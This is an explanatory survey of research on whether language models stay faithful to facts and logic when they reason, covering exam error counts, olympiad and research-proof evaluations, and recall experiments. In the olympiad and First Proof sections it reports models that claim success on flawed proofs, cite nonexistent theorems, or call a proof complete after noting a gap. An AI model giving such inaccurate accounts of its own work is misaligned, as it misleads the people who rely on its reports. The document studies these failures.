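# How faithful language models are to facts when they reason, and whether they can be held to them

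## Where the question comes from and what faithfulness means

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and many people now ask them for solutions that take a long series of steps, such as mathematical proofs or answers to physics problems. Such a solution depends on facts, and each step has to follow from the earlier ones. Models often set out a sensible plan and then misstate or misapply a fact, or make a mistake in easy algebra. Researchers call these failures of faithfulness. The word has two senses that are easy to confuse. The written steps may be faithful to a body of facts, or to the computation that actually produced the answer.

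### How a model writes a solution

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(next token | all tokens so far). The software around the model picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted text well. No step in this loop looks up a fact or tests a claim, and if the model writes a false line, that line becomes part of the text it continues from.

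The facts in a model's output can come from its weights or its input. Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights alone. The input can include the problem statement, a page the user pastes in, or a search result. A model asked for the boiling point of ethanol without any document depends on its weights. If the input includes a data sheet with the figure, the model can copy it, but the generation loop does not guarantee that it will.

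A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. In 2023, researchers commonly obtained one by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. A reasoning model doesn't need this prompt because its developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought first. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers take a strong base model and train it further on worked examples from another reasoning model or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards the good attempts.

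Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, trained a model to help Indian students prepare for entrance exams. The program that scores the model's attempts during training compares the final answer with the answer key, allowing numbers to be off by about 1 per cent, and multiplies the result by a format score that depends on how many characters the model wrote and where. It does not check the reasoning steps, so a chain of thought that relies on a false law of physics can score as high as a sound one if both end on the right number.

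### One exam problem in three stages

The question of holding a model to facts became concrete in 2023 with a test set drawn from one of those exams. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) introduced JEEBench, a set of 515 problems from the 2016 to 2023 editions of JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Arora and colleagues dropped every problem with a diagram, about 40 per cent of the original total, which left 236 problems in mathematics, 156 in chemistry and 123 in physics. The exam covers these subjects at pre-college level, but it is hard. In May 2026, 179,694 candidates sat both papers, 56,880 qualified, and the highest score was 330 out of 360 (JEE (Advanced), 2026).

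In one of the physics problems, a stick of mass 1.6 kg and length l leans on a smooth wall of height h, with a little of the stick extending past the top. The stick makes an angle of 30° with the wall, and its foot rests on a rough floor. The wall pushes at right angles to the stick, with a force equal in magnitude to the floor's upward push. The candidate has to find the ratio h/l and the friction f at the foot.

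The solver first has to recall the rules for a body at rest: the horizontal forces sum to zero, the vertical forces sum to zero, and so do the torques (turning effects) about any point. The problem statement contains none of these rules. Next the solver applies them to this particular stick. With R₁ for the wall's push, R₂ for the floor's upward push and mg for the weight, they become:

- horizontal forces: f = R₁ cos 30°
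- vertical forces: R₁ sin 30° + R₂ = mg
- torques about the foot: R₁ · h/cos 30° = mg · (l/2) sin 30°
- given in the problem: R₁ = R₂

The second and fourth lines give R₁ = mg/(1 + sin 30°) = ⅔mg. Substituting this into the torque equation gives h/l = 3√3/16, or about 0.32. Substituting it into the first line, with g = 10, gives f = 16√3/3, or about 9.2 newtons.

A solver can fail at each stage. One who doesn't recall the torque rule makes a recall error, and can still find the friction but not h/l, because h and l appear only in the torque equation. One who has all the rules but draws the wall's push as horizontal, as in the ordinary textbook problem of a ladder against a wall, makes an application error and gets a friction of 16 newtons. Dropping the √3 in the last line is an execution error and gives 3/16, one of the exam's wrong options. Arora and colleagues call these conceptual, grounding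 and computation errors, respectively. The names used here are plainer and avoid confusion, since "grounding" more often means tying a model's output to identified sources.

### The first errors in 100 solutions

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model that Arora and colleagues tested. They read the solutions it wrote under the step-by-step prompt for 100 randomly chosen problems, and recorded only the first error they noticed in each. In 34 solutions GPT-4 failed to retrieve the necessary concepts (a recall error), in 30 it made a mistake in algebra or arithmetic (an execution error), and in 15 it didn't turn the concepts into the right equations (an application error). It misread one question, and 20 solutions had no flaw.

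Their examples illustrate the categories. GPT-4 wrote that no general method exists for equations such as dy/dx = y²/(x² + xy + 4x + 2y + 4). It had failed to recall a standard substitution. The denominator factors as (x + 2)(x + 2 + y), so replacing x + 2 with a new variable reduces the problem to a textbook type. In a chemistry problem, GPT-4 correctly gave bromine seven outer electrons, but then subtracted ten for its five bonds to fluorine. It got −3 remaining electrons, wrote that this was impossible, and drew a conclusion from it anyway. (Bromine supplies one electron per bond, so two remain.) In the execution error, GPT-4 squared 2 − 4y² and got 4 − 8y² instead of 4 − 16y² + 16y⁴.

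The count stops at the first error in each solution, so it does not show how many more errors followed, and a solution counted under recall may well have had bad algebra too. Seven of the 27 correct answers in the sample came with faulty reasoning. The execution errors were mostly in manipulating symbols, as GPT-4 was already accurate on small numbers. When the researchers gave a later version of GPT-4 a basic calculator, its score on the full set fell from 30.3 to 27.4 per cent, and it sometimes called calculator functions that did not exist.

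In their discussion, Arora and colleagues add that for many problems GPT-4 gives a sketch of the correct, human-like solution, and that it sometimes "commits grave errors in trivial steps". This is an impression from reading, as they did not count the correct sketches or grade the steps by difficulty. In the 34 recall cases in their table, the sketch itself lacked a concept that the problem needed, so at most the 45 solutions that first went wrong in application or execution could be sound plans carried out badly.

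### Scores since 2023

GPT-4 scored 30.9 per cent on the full JEEBench set, 35.0 with the step-by-step prompt and 38.9 when the researchers took a majority vote over eight attempts. Random guessing scores 10.5. By June 2025, Guha and colleagues had measured a score of 72.4 for OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model with only 7 billion weights. They had trained it purely by imitation, on 1.2 million worked examples from a larger model.

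JEEBench scores depend partly on the form of the answer. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, correctly answered 68.2 per cent of the problems with whole-number answers but 48.5 per cent of those with decimal answers. It attributes the gap to the narrower range of possible whole-number answers, but the decimal problems could instead be harder. GPT-4 showed a similar gap in 2023, scoring 25.6 per cent on whole-number problems and 17.5 per cent on decimal ones, which fits either explanation.

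Models have also improved rapidly on newer editions of the exam. Arora and colleagues projected that GPT-4 would score 77 marks out of 360 on the 2023 papers. In *mmJEE-Eval*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) gave models images of the 2025 papers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 300, against 332 for the best human candidate. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 83.9 per cent of their 1,460 questions from 2019 to 2025. *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025), by the Chinese company ByteDance's Seed team, places both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the company's own Seed1.6-Thinking among India's top ten on the 2025 exam, and reports that Seed1.6-Thinking got a perfect mathematics score in all five runs. Outlook Business gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in ByteDance's test as 336.2, higher than any human candidate's.

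These figures do not agree well. Mukherjee and Ghosh measured the same Gemini 2.5 Pro at 254 marks on the same exam, or 285 when they let it skip questions on which its repeated answers disagreed. A model's score on the same exam can evidently change by 80 marks depending on how the test is set up. Even the lower figures put these 2025 models far above GPT-4, and the higher ones leave little room for the exam to distinguish between good models.

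High scores do not show which errors remain. Mukherjee and Ghosh tried to find out by having another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, rate 400 outputs from five models on dimensions based partly on JEEBench's categories, then reviewing the ratings themselves. GPT-5 got 6.9 out of 10 for concepts, 6.8 for application and 6.9 for computation. Llama 4 Scout got a higher rating on all three, although it answers fewer than half as many questions correctly, so the ratings are a poor guide to how often either model makes each kind of error. Ability still seems to be uneven. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 finds better performance in mathematics, coding and science but still describes AI capabilities as "jagged".

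### The question, and two meanings of faithfulness

The errors of recall and application led Arora and colleagues to ask whether one can augment a language model so that what it generates is "constrained by faithfulness to a set of facts". They predicted that such a system would reason robustly, which they considered critical for long tasks, but they ran no experiment to test the prediction. This leaves the questions of whether anyone can build such a system and whether it would make long reasoning reliable.

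In the same work, the algebra errors prompted a separate question about whether one can build models faithful to mathematical logic. Recall and application account for 49 of the first errors and execution for 30. The questions are separate because a list of true facts about mechanics does not by itself stop a model from squaring an expression wrongly.

Testing whether a model is faithful to a set of facts requires a definition of faithfulness. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, offers a usable one. A step in a chain of thought is context-faithful to a set of references R if every claim it introduces either has direct support in R or follows from R by valid deduction. A step fails if it contradicts R or adds a claim that R does not support.

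Process faithfulness is a different property, which a chain of thought has if the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Writing the steps before the answer doesn't guarantee this, because training can shape the text for other reasons. During the training of Aryabhata 2, Rastogi and colleagues noticed that the model often gave its answer straight after its reasoning, with too little explanation for a student, so they rewarded longer closing text. Students now get a fuller explanation, but the reward doesn't require it to match the reasoning that came before.

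An example shows how the two properties combine. Suppose a model is given a sheet that reads "Rod A is copper. Copper conducts electricity." The user asks whether rod A conducts and adds that it probably does. The model answers yes every time.

| | The steps reflect how the model reached "yes" | The steps do not reflect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Context-faithful** | It writes "Rod A is copper and copper conducts, so rod A conducts", and combining those two facts did produce the answer. | It writes the same sentence, but the user's guess produced the answer. |
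| **Not context-faithful** | It writes "Rod A is silver, so it conducts". It misread the sheet, and the misreading produced the answer. | It writes "Rod A is silver, so it conducts", but the user's guess produced the answer. |

A reader who has the sheet can tell the upper row from the lower one, but not the left column from the right, because the text within each row is identical. To distinguish the columns, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the user's guess and checking whether the answer changes.

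Neither property is the same as truth. If the sheet is wrong and rod A is painted plastic, the sentence in the upper row is false but still context-faithful. If a model adds that copper melts at about 1,085 °C, the claim is true, but the step fails the test because the sheet does not support it. Holding a model to a set of facts can make its claims only as reliable as those facts.

The definition also applies only to the lines a model writes, so it does not cover omissions, which matter for the exam solutions. Bad algebra fails because it is not a valid deduction, and so does a rule applied to the wrong force. But suppose a solver of the stick problem has a textbook page with all three equilibrium rules and uses only the two about forces. Every line is context-faithful, yet the solver never finds h/l. A set of facts fixes that kind of recall error only if it contains the missing concept and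 the model brings that concept up when the solution needs it.

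## Errors that experts find in written solutions

The JEEBench count covers one model from 2023. Mathematicians and AI researchers have since read hundreds more solutions line by line, and the pattern of errors has changed. Weaker models still get many problems wrong because of bad arithmetic, but the strongest rarely do. Errors in their proofs tend to occur at the hardest step, where the model asserts something false or unproved and then reasons correctly from it.

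### Wrong answers from a 2024 model

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, made the later count that most resembles JEEBench's. They used Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, and the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a collection that runs from secondary school to early university level. The model wrote a chain of thought of at most 1,024 tokens for each problem. The researchers left out the solutions that ran out of room, read the 583 that ended on a wrong answer, and sorted the errors into 21 classes. One solution could count under several classes. Regrouped by kind of error, the counts are:

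| Kind of error | What it covers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Misremembered theorems and formulas (19), confused concepts (13) | 32 |
| Application | Theorems used where their conditions fail, or with the wrong conclusion (77); wrong values put into a suitable formula (14) | 91 |
| Execution | Bad arithmetic, algebra or counting (135); a correct result miscopied into the final answer (37) | 172 |
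| Misreading the problem | Misread figures; conditions ignored, invented or misunderstood | 185 |
| Other faults of logic | Invalid inferences, a wrong choice among candidate answers, a poor strategy | 139 |

Another 15 solutions turned out to be correct or to have a faulty answer key.

Recall errors were GPT-4's most common first error on JEEBench, but they are the smallest group among Llama-3.3's errors on MATH. Part of the difference must come from the problems, since MATH is easier than JEE Advanced and a model is more likely to recall the concepts it needs. Llama usually recalled the theorem but used it where it didn't apply, or got the arithmetic wrong. In the 37 miscopied answers, it had already derived the correct result. But Llama-3.3 is not a reasoning model, so these counts are weak evidence about the models people use now.

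### Olympiad proofs in 2025

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students that requires full proofs. Each model attempted each problem four times, giving 264 solutions. All four judges had been on a national olympiad team or in the final stage of selection for one. For each problem, two judges independently marked the solutions out of seven points and recorded the first step in each that was wrong or inadequately explained.

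The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, OpenAI's o3 got 9.1 and its o4-mini 8.0, and the other seven models got 2.0 or less. The marking was not fully blind, because the judges marked these top four models after the first round and could identify them. The scores were soon out of date. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*.

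Models have kept making the same kinds of error even as their scores have changed. The judges most often traced the first failure to logic, such as an unjustified leap or a wrong reason for a step. Models, especially o3-mini, skipped crucial steps by calling them "trivial". They also generalized from patterns in small cases without proof. Invented citations were among Gemini 2.5 Pro's most frequent mistakes. The algebra was mostly sound. The original DeepSeek-R1 made more computational errors than the other models, but its May version made no critical ones. Olympiad problems need less calculation than JEE problems, so comparing results on the two probably exaggerates how much models improved at algebra after 2023.

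QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly worked out that all even numbers solve the fifth problem, but then gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewards a single final answer in a marked box, which trains a model to give one for every problem.

Human contestants usually know when they have not solved a problem. The models almost always claimed success, and the judges note only two exceptions, both by o3. A model's confidence was therefore little evidence that its solution was correct.

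### Hairer's question and the first batch of First Proof

Olympiad problems have short solutions, and similar problems are common online. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians started First Proof, a series of tests that avoids both limitations. They published ten questions from their own research, each of which had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online. Just before publication they gave the questions to GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues each explain what was wrong with the best attempts at the question they had set.

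Martin Hairer's question concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure μ, a probability distribution from quantum field theory. A draw from μ is a random field u on a three-dimensional box whose opposite faces are joined. Two distributions are equivalent if they give probability zero to exactly the same events. Hairer asked whether adding a fixed smooth function ψ, not identically zero, to every draw gives a distribution equivalent to μ, and the correct answer is that it does not.

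In some attempts the model started from the claim that μ is equivalent to the free field measure ν, a simpler distribution without interactions. Hairer writes that it then correctly deduced the wrong answer. The deduction can go like this:

1. μ is equivalent to ν. (False.)
2. ν is equivalent to its own shift by ψ. (True, by the Cameron–Martin theorem.)
3. Shifting both sides of line 1 by ψ shows that shifted μ is equivalent to shifted ν. (Valid.)
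4. So shifted μ is equivalent to shifted ν, which is equivalent to ν, which is equivalent to μ. (Valid.)

Line 1 is true in two dimensions but false in three, as the physicist James Glimm observed in the 1960s. This recall error is especially plausible because the model gave a real fact about a closely related case.

Hairer and Jacopo Peroni's proof shows what the false premise hides. Let u_N be the field u with all frequencies above N removed, and define

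X_N(u) = (log N)^(−γ) · ∫ (u_N³ − 3c_N u_N + 9d_N u_N) ψ dx, with ½ < γ < 1.

Here the constants c_N and d_N grow with N, d_N at least as fast as log N. For a field drawn from μ, X_N tends to 0 with probability one. Replacing u with u + ψ adds the term 9d_N (log N)^(−γ) · ∫ ψ_N ψ dx, which grows at least as fast as (log N)^(1−γ), so X_N no longer tends to 0. The event "X_N tends to 0" therefore has probability one before the shift and zero after it. Line 1 implies that no such event exists, so a solver who believes line 1 has no reason to look for one.

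Several other post-mortems describe a false claim at the centre of an otherwise orderly proof. Paul Nelson traced one failure to a "standard Howe-vector existence result" with a condition that never holds. Shmuel Weinberger found a false theorem about fixed points, to which shifting the whole number line by a fixed distance is a counterexample. Andrew Blumberg saw runs that attributed non-existent lemmas to a real paper, and one that cited a paper that does not exist. Mohammed Abouzaid's problem was to find a way to smooth a surface made of flat faces. The model smoothed each corner correctly but assumed it could choose separate neighbourhoods for the edges and the corners, although every edge ends at a corner.

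None of the ten post-mortems attributes a failure to arithmetic or algebra, though calculation errors appeared in the wider pool of attempts, which included entries from companies and the public. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that models cite a result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. The magazine counts two correct proofs from public models in the authors' own tests, five from an unreleased OpenAI model and about six from Google's Aletheia. For some problems, OpenAI had a person choose the best of a few attempts, so its count doesn't show how often the model succeeds in a single try.

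### Eight proofs with unsupported premises

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) argue in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* that unsupported premises are a more common failure than invented theorems, and that letting the model look up real theorems, a proposed remedy for invented ones, would miss them. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than those in the First Proof tests, write eight proofs for Hairer's, Nelson's and Blumberg's questions. All eight were wrong or incomplete.

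Their program extracted 22 citations and matched 16 of them to papers online. They could not confirm that any of the other six was invented. The matching was lenient because it required only one author's surname, and it accepted an entry that gave a well-known topologist the wrong initials. The check therefore does not rule out invented citations.

Reading the eight proofs by hand turned up at least one unsupported premise in each. One run on Hairer's question asserted the false equivalence in line 1 and called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", without a citation or a proof. A search for such phrases, followed by a second model's judgment, found the problem in only four of the proofs. The other four did not use such phrases for their unsupported premises. One of them applied a genuine theorem about integrals as though an extra factor in the problem made no difference,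 although that factor was the point of the question.

Eight proofs from a mid-tier model are enough to show that this failure occurs without an obviously fake citation, but not to estimate how common it is. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee picked the three questions because the First Proof post-mortems had already linked them to invented citations or unsupported premises. Their sample contained no correct proofs, so they could not check how often sound proofs also leave a premise unsupported. Stronger models did invent sources for Blumberg's question, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the difference comes from the model or from their small sample.

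### What 30 referees found in June 2026

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) formally tested four AI systems on ten new unpublished problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to divide up a problem and check the work. The organizers recruited 30 expert referees and gave each anonymous submission to two or three of them. To pass, a submission had to be essentially flawless or need only minor revisions. An error counted as minor only if a specialist could obviously fix it and nobody would need to check the correction.

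One harness lost an answer to a technical fault, which left 39 submissions. The editors passed 17, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did best with six passes. The lost answer was also ProofCouncil's, to a problem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". Nine of the 19 rejections went to Princeton's Momus. Its developers reported that apparent timeouts had corrupted the run, so the rejection total overstates how often a working system failed.

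The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail while "glossing over the most difficult steps". For example, one submission included an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. In 2023, Arora and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4 found a sensible approach and then made mistakes in trivial steps. By 2026, the trivial steps were mostly right, and the gaps were usually in the hard steps.

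The editors' summaries describe 22 submissions that did not pass. In nine of them, a decisive step relied on a source that did not contain the claim, did not apply, or came with no explanation of how it applied. The seemingly smallest of these errors came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which had to show that a randomly driven equation has at most one invariant measure, roughly a long-run statistical steady state. It cited a result as holding for every starting point when the result holds only for almost every one. The exceptions have probability zero under the known steady state, but a second steady state could be concentrated entirely on them, so the proof fails. According to the editors, a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error. ProofCouncil, which mainly used the same OpenAI model, solved the problem with a new argument that all three referees rated essentially flawless.

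Another problem involves coins that each have a weight and land heads with probability p, where the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved this for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it for all p up to ⅓ might be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) both claimed to have proved it for that whole range. Each reduced the problem to lemmas that it attributed to published work, but the cited sources do not seem to contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to a key lemma in the UCLA solution. One of ChatGPT's lemmas, even in a slightly weaker form, would settle a version of another open conjecture.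 The rest of ChatGPT's argument was straightforward and appeared correct. ProofCouncil passed by proving only the cases p = 1/k and, for k of at least 6, p = 2/k.

The clearest invention was in a geometry problem set by Larry Guth. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement Guth had asked it to prove.

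None of the 22 summaries attributes the failure to arithmetic slips. The closest case is a Momus solution with two false inequalities on its first page. A referee refuted them by scaling every length by a factor c and noting that one side grew as c⁴ and the other as c⁵.

The systems were also somewhat more likely to point out gaps in their proofs than the olympiad models of 2025. In at least five of the 22 failures, the system wrote that its proof was incomplete, although in one of the five it then continued as if the proof were complete.

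### Correct proofs with poor citations in October 2026

The third batch followed in October, with five new or updated systems. First Proof (2026) reports in its press release that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each two more than in June by the organizers' count. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Humanize, a harness running on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and all its submissions had major errors.

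In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the referees this time scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.5 (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). A wrong proof could therefore lose a system points, while a blank answer scored zero. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. MerLean, from an academic team, solved four of the ten.

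Most of the remaining problems were with sources and explanation. The referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Seven of the solutions were correct, so at least three correct proofs did not properly credit the work they relied on. Astra had web search, so access to the literature was not enough to ensure adequate citations. ProofCouncil, which used Astra as a base model, cited sources adequately in seven solutions. Its exposition was weaker than its mathematics and received a negative average score for a third of its answers. Poor citations don't make a proof incorrect, but they prevent readers from tracing each borrowed claim to its source.

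### Local failures in promising work

Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a problem for Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions run by the research group Epoch AI. The solution has seven steps and ends in a large whole number. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, a report that Naskręcki generated with an AI coding tool, analyses eleven independent attempts by an unnamed frontier model, one of which was correct.

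He calls the pattern a "last-mile" failure, in which the model finds the right framework but cannot finish. His own step-by-step scores only partly support that. All eleven attempts at least partly found the first two steps, but only the successful one fully found the third, and nine entirely missed the seventh, a symmetry that makes most of the calculation cancel. The best failed attempt fully found four steps and partly found two more, so it had most of a plan. Three others scored 1 or less out of 7 and guessed the answer by extrapolating from small cases, and their guesses were 6.4 to 6.8 per cent too high. Most of these failures came from missing ideas, and careless execution played a smaller part.

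A sign error in work released by OpenAI is a clearer example of a local slip. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). OpenAI attached an explanation to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions and replace an outdated reference.

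A wrong sign is an execution error of the kind that GPT-4 made in school algebra, and here it invalidated three of the 722 research papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes some of the results that stood. One paper is 199 pages long, which leaves many places for a sign error. In it, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie. The proof is among the roughly two fifths of the results with a computer-checked version, and an outside group replicated the check.

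The release also shows how a mistake can spread between papers. Its proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other manuscripts from the release. An error in either could invalidate the proof, even if its own 62 pages contain no mistakes.

### How far reading can go

The JEEBench and olympiad readers recorded only the first error in each solution. Since a solver normally has to recall a concept before calculating with it, such counts tend to overstate recall errors and understate execution errors. Yoshida and colleagues allowed several labels for each solution and found far more execution errors than recall errors, but they also used an easier problem set and a weaker model, so the size of this bias is unknown.

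How often experts find errors also depends on how the problems were chosen. Before the second batch, the First Proof team tried candidate problems on several models and dropped any that the models solved. It dropped two largely because the answer followed quickly from published work. Such a test shows how models fail at the edge of their ability, and will make failure look more common than it is in everyday research. OpenAI's release has the opposite bias because its 372 problems are the model's successes. Leech and colleagues put the number of problems the company gave its model at about 4,000, and outsiders haven't seen what went wrong in the rest. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures to avoid both biases.

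Expert readers also miss errors, so the number found so far is a minimum, except where a computer has checked the proof. Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding of the second batch, Harvard FAS reports. The referees of one submission debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a supposedly published fact that they thought was probably true but could not find in the literature. The October release was far too large for anyone to read closely in a few days. More than three dozen mathematicians reacted to it with words such as "overwhelming", according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

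Even a perfect reader could not tell from a written solution what caused an error. A model that wrote line 1 of the argument about Hairer's question may never have learned that the equivalence fails in three dimensions, or it may have learned this and failed to use it. The written proof would be the same in both cases. One way to find out is to ask the model about that fact separately.

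## Experiments on recall: is the fact missing or out of reach?

Even when a model is asked about a single fact on its own, a wrong answer does not show whether it never learned the fact or learned it but could not recall it for that question. Holding a model to a fact it never learned requires more training or a document that states the fact, while a longer chain of thought may be enough for a fact it did learn. Several experiments from 2026 try to distinguish the two cases, mostly with short facts about people, places and dates.

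### Stored facts and known facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten questions:

- Two encoding tasks give the model the article's text up to the missing name. In one the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the name.
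- Two direct questions, worded differently, ask for the bassist without giving the article's text.
- Two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse ones with a list of possible answers.

Thirteen models answered each question eight times, and another model graded the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without a chain of thought. It counts as known if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions. The combinations give five profiles, shown here as percentages of the facts for four of the models:

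| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 85.2 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with a chain of thought | 13.0 | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with a chain of thought | 0.5 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without one | 0.9 | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
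| Inference without encoding | No | Only with a chain of thought | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, whereas the small Gemma models mostly lack them. Without a chain of thought, the two large models still fail to recall roughly 25 to 33 per cent of the facts. When reasoning models write a chain of thought first, they recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they encode but cannot recall directly. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall has replaced storage as the main limit on factual accuracy.

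### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

The test for knowing a fact is stricter than the test for encoding it, which widens the gap. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each question about a fact, whatever its type and independently of the others. It would count as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of the facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent. This model has no special difficulty with recall, yet its gap is about as large as GPT-5's. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because a real model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next.

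GPT-5's results on each type of question give a better estimate. Of the facts it encodes, it passes all four questions for about 65 per cent, both direct questions for 82.9 per cent and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. The direct questions are the fairer comparison, since they ask for the same answer as the encoding tasks. Counting a fact as known when the model passes those two would cut the unrecalled share from about 35 per cent to 17, so about half of that share comes from requiring answers in both directions. The 17 per cent is still somewhat inflated, because the model has to pass both direct questions but only one encoding task. Calderon and colleagues found similar patterns with other pass marks, but changing the pass mark does not remove this imbalance.

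The same problem affects their result on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5 per cent from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalls 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular facts and 63.3 per cent of the encoded rare ones. The researchers infer that models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. But much of this pattern could arise simply because questions about rare facts are harder. If the imaginary model has a 97 per cent chance of passing each question about a popular fact and an 89 per cent chance for a rare one, it encodes nearly all the facts of both kinds, but directly recalls 89 per cent of the popular ones and 63 per cent of the rare ones.

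The effect of a chain of thought is stronger evidence, because the four questions and the pass mark are the same with and without it. GPT-5 passes on another 21.5 per cent of the facts when it writes a chain of thought, though it has no documents or search in either condition. Its weights must have contained those facts in some form, or other facts from which it could work them out. Calderon and colleagues think recall is more likely, because the questions require no deduction and because reasoning models recover under 20 per cent of the facts they do not encode. The models' eight answers also became more consistently correct, so the gain doesn't come from more varied guessing.

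A step-by-step prompt did not have the same effect on the Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning. With the prompt, three of the four models were more likely to get at least one of the eight answers right but less likely to get nearly all of them right. Training in reasoning may therefore enable a model to use its chain of thought for recall, although the Gemma models also differ from the others in size and many other ways.

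A later benchmark, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the scoring rule matters. It tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about rare facts for which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The three strongest models gave neither account, or included a wrong one, on only 2 to 3 per cent of the questions, but the best of them, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on just 52.4 per cent. Pan and colleagues did not test encoding separately, so a missing account may be one the model never learned or one it left out. Recall was more often complete when more web documents supported the less common account.

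### Why a chain of thought helps with simple facts

Writing out reasoning steps can help a model recall a simple fact, such as a bassist's name, which is odd because the question has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They tested 1,000 questions from each of two sets of short factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one of up to 100 attempts was correct, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, though few questions had that label.

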